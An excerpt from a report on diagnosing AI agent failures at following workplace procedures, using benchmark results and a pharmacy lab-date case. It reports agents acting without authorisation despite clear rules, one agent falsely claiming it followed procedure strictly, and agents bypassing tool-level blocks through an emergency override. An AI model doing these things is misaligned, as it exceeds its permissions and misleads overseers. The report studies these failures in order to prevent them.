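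Consistency across repeated runs also doesn't reliably show whether a failure came from a gap in the instructions or happened despite a clear rule. AM-Bench's agents failed in all 2,880 runs with a missing constraint, and GPT-5.5 repeated the same unauthorised dismissal despite a clear rule. Behaviour can also vary when the text is explicit. Schabert and Peters found that Ministral 3 8B used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, even with the whole rewritten text.

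GLM-5.3's results on AM-Bench varied between runs. Across the six altered versions, it completed 36.1% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and 12.3% in all three. Huang and colleagues report these figures only for the altered versions, so we can't tell from them whether gaps in the instructions make an agent less consistent.

Failures on explicit instructions differ most clearly in how they can be fixed. Rewriting the dismissal rule would add nothing, because it already names the two people who can authorise a dismissal. Asking the model to reason for longer doesn't reliably help either. On the handbook tasks, longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 percentage points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7.

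Moving a rule may work better than rewording it, as the grant payment suggests. In a small test with nine older models, *Harness-IF* also found that when two instructions conflicted, models tended to follow the one in a system prompt, project file or user request over the one in a tool or skill description.

Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules outside the model, for instance with a program that checks each tool call. Such a check works only if the agent can't waive it. Many of the tools in *Unfinished-Bench* blocked the forbidden action but had an emergency option that accepted any stated reason. In the runs that a judge model examined, agents broke rules most often by using that option.

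### Four tests on one case

Four tests can help determine whether a gap in the instructions caused a particular failure: restoring the missing information, presenting the rule alone, repeating the run, and checking whether competent people disagree about the right action. One case in *HANDBOOK.md* illustrates these tests.

A pharmacy's handbook requires a patient's lab result to be no more than six months old when staff ask an insurer to approve a drug. If the result is older, staff must put the request on hold. The result in the patient's folder was dated 29 September 2025, so it was one day too old when the agent handled the request on 30 March 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the lab report, although the date was also in the file's name. It then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

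The rule is slightly less clear than it looks. By the calendar, six months end on 29 March, but somebody who counts in days might accept the result, because 182 days have passed, which is exactly 26 weeks and just under half of a 365-day year.

The pharmacy could restore the missing information by adding that a result from 29 September is valid up to and including 29 March, then run the agent again on the same case. If the agent now puts the request on hold, the unclear limit probably contributed to the error. If it still sends the request, something else is wrong. The added sentence should clarify the limit without telling the agent to check the lab report, because a reminder could also correct an agent that had understood the rule but forgotten it.

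**Presenting the rule alone** means giving the model just the rule and the two dates, then asking whether staff may send the request. If it answers no, it can apply the rule, and the failure came from the rest of the task. If it answers yes, it counted the months differently or made an arithmetic mistake, and its working should show which.

Repeating the run can help distinguish random failures from those with a stable cause. If an agent fails at random in 20% of runs, it will fail three times in a row only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Three failures in three runs would suggest a stable cause, though that could be a gap in the instructions, a tendency to skip the check or a fault in a tool. If the agent opens the report in only some runs, and always puts the request on hold in those runs, the problem is the skipped check.

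One way to test whether the text is clear is to give the same handbook and folder to several experienced clerks from other pharmacies and have each decide alone. They should come from elsewhere because the pharmacy's own staff may know how it counts six months. If the clerks disagree, the six-month limit needs a definition. If they all put the request on hold, the text is clear enough for people who know the work, although it may still rely on something pharmacy clerks take for granted.

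The tests can give different answers for the same case. The clerks might disagree about the 182 days even though the agent never worked out the age of the result. On the published evidence, this is mainly a failure on an explicit instruction, because the agent skipped a check that the handbook required. The unclear limit would matter more for an agent that did the check. A submission tool that calculated the age and rejected old results would deal with both problems, since programming it would require someone to define six months.

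### A clear rule with an unclear condition

Suppose the refund procedure says, "If the return looks suspicious, get the supervisor's permission before paying." The action is clear, but "suspicious" is vague. An agent that pays without asking may have judged the return normal, or judged it suspicious and ignored the rule.

Qi and colleagues' method of deleting the condition helps here, but it can't tell a vague condition from a clear one that the model misjudged. A third version of the rule would, with a definite condition such as "if the customer has already had three refunds this month". Someone would then run all three versions on a case in which the supervisor wants to be asked and the customer has had three refunds:

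- If the agent asks under the definite condition but not under the vague one, the wording was the problem.
- If it asks only when there is no condition, it misjudges even a clear condition.
- If it never asks, it is failing to carry out the action itself.

The power-on rule is conditional too. An agent that skips the call may have assumed the light was already on, although it could have checked. The models tested in SOP-Maze similarly misjudged clear conditions.

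A harness can also drop a rule from the model's context even when the company's document states it clearly. The harness in *Unfinished-Bench* has the model summarise the earlier conversation when the conversation gets too long. If a summary left out the two-signature rule, rewriting the document wouldn't help. Investigators therefore need a record of the text in the model's context when it acted, as well as a copy of the procedure.

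Some failures combine a gap in the instructions with a broken rule, as when the refund agent misread "full amount" and also didn't get the supervisor's permission. A run that still fails after someone fills the gap therefore doesn't prove that the original text was clear.

### How many failures come from gaps?

Comparing failure rates before and after a rewrite gives a rough estimate of how many failures better text can remove. With the original procedures, Schabert and Peters' agent failed 39.2% of tasks. With the more specific versions, it failed 17.4%. The reduction as a share of the original failures is:

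(39.2 − 17.4) / 39.2 ≈ 56%

If ungrounded answers count as failures too, the rate fell from 39.4% to 21.6%:

(39.4 − 21.6) / 39.4 ≈ 45%

Both percentages were calculated for this report from the paper's published averages. They cover one model, DeepSeek V3.2, on 12 benchmark procedures, some of which the researchers had corrected using the same tasks.

Even for these procedures, the figures only estimate the share of failures that gaps in the instructions caused. The rewrite named the exact tool for each step, which may also have helped the model follow steps that were already clear. That would make the estimate too high, while any gaps left in the new text would make it too low. The averages also show only the net change, so they hide any tasks that the agent got right before the rewrite and wrong afterwards.

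In AM-Bench, 23.5% of runs with full instructions failed, nearly all because the agent didn't finish the work. Across the six altered versions, an average of 80.3% failed. If 23.5% of the altered runs would have failed even without the gaps, those runs account for 23.5 / 80.3 ≈ 29% of the failures in the altered versions, and the gaps account for the other 71%. These shares are also this report's calculations, and they depend on a test in which every altered task had a gap, agents' questions went unanswered, and agents were graded on rules they hadn't received.

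The share in a real office depends heavily on how many of its jobs involve a gap. If an agent fails 20% of jobs with clear instructions and 80% of jobs with a gap, a gap adds 60 percentage points to the failure rate.

| Jobs with a gap, out of 1,000 | All failures | Failures added by gaps | Share added by gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 230 | 30 | 13% |
| 500 | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The agent is the same in both rows, but better wording could prevent 13% of its failures in one office and 60% in the other. An organisation can estimate its own preventable share by randomly sampling failed jobs, having someone who knows the work fill any gaps in the instructions, and running each job several times with both the old and new instructions.
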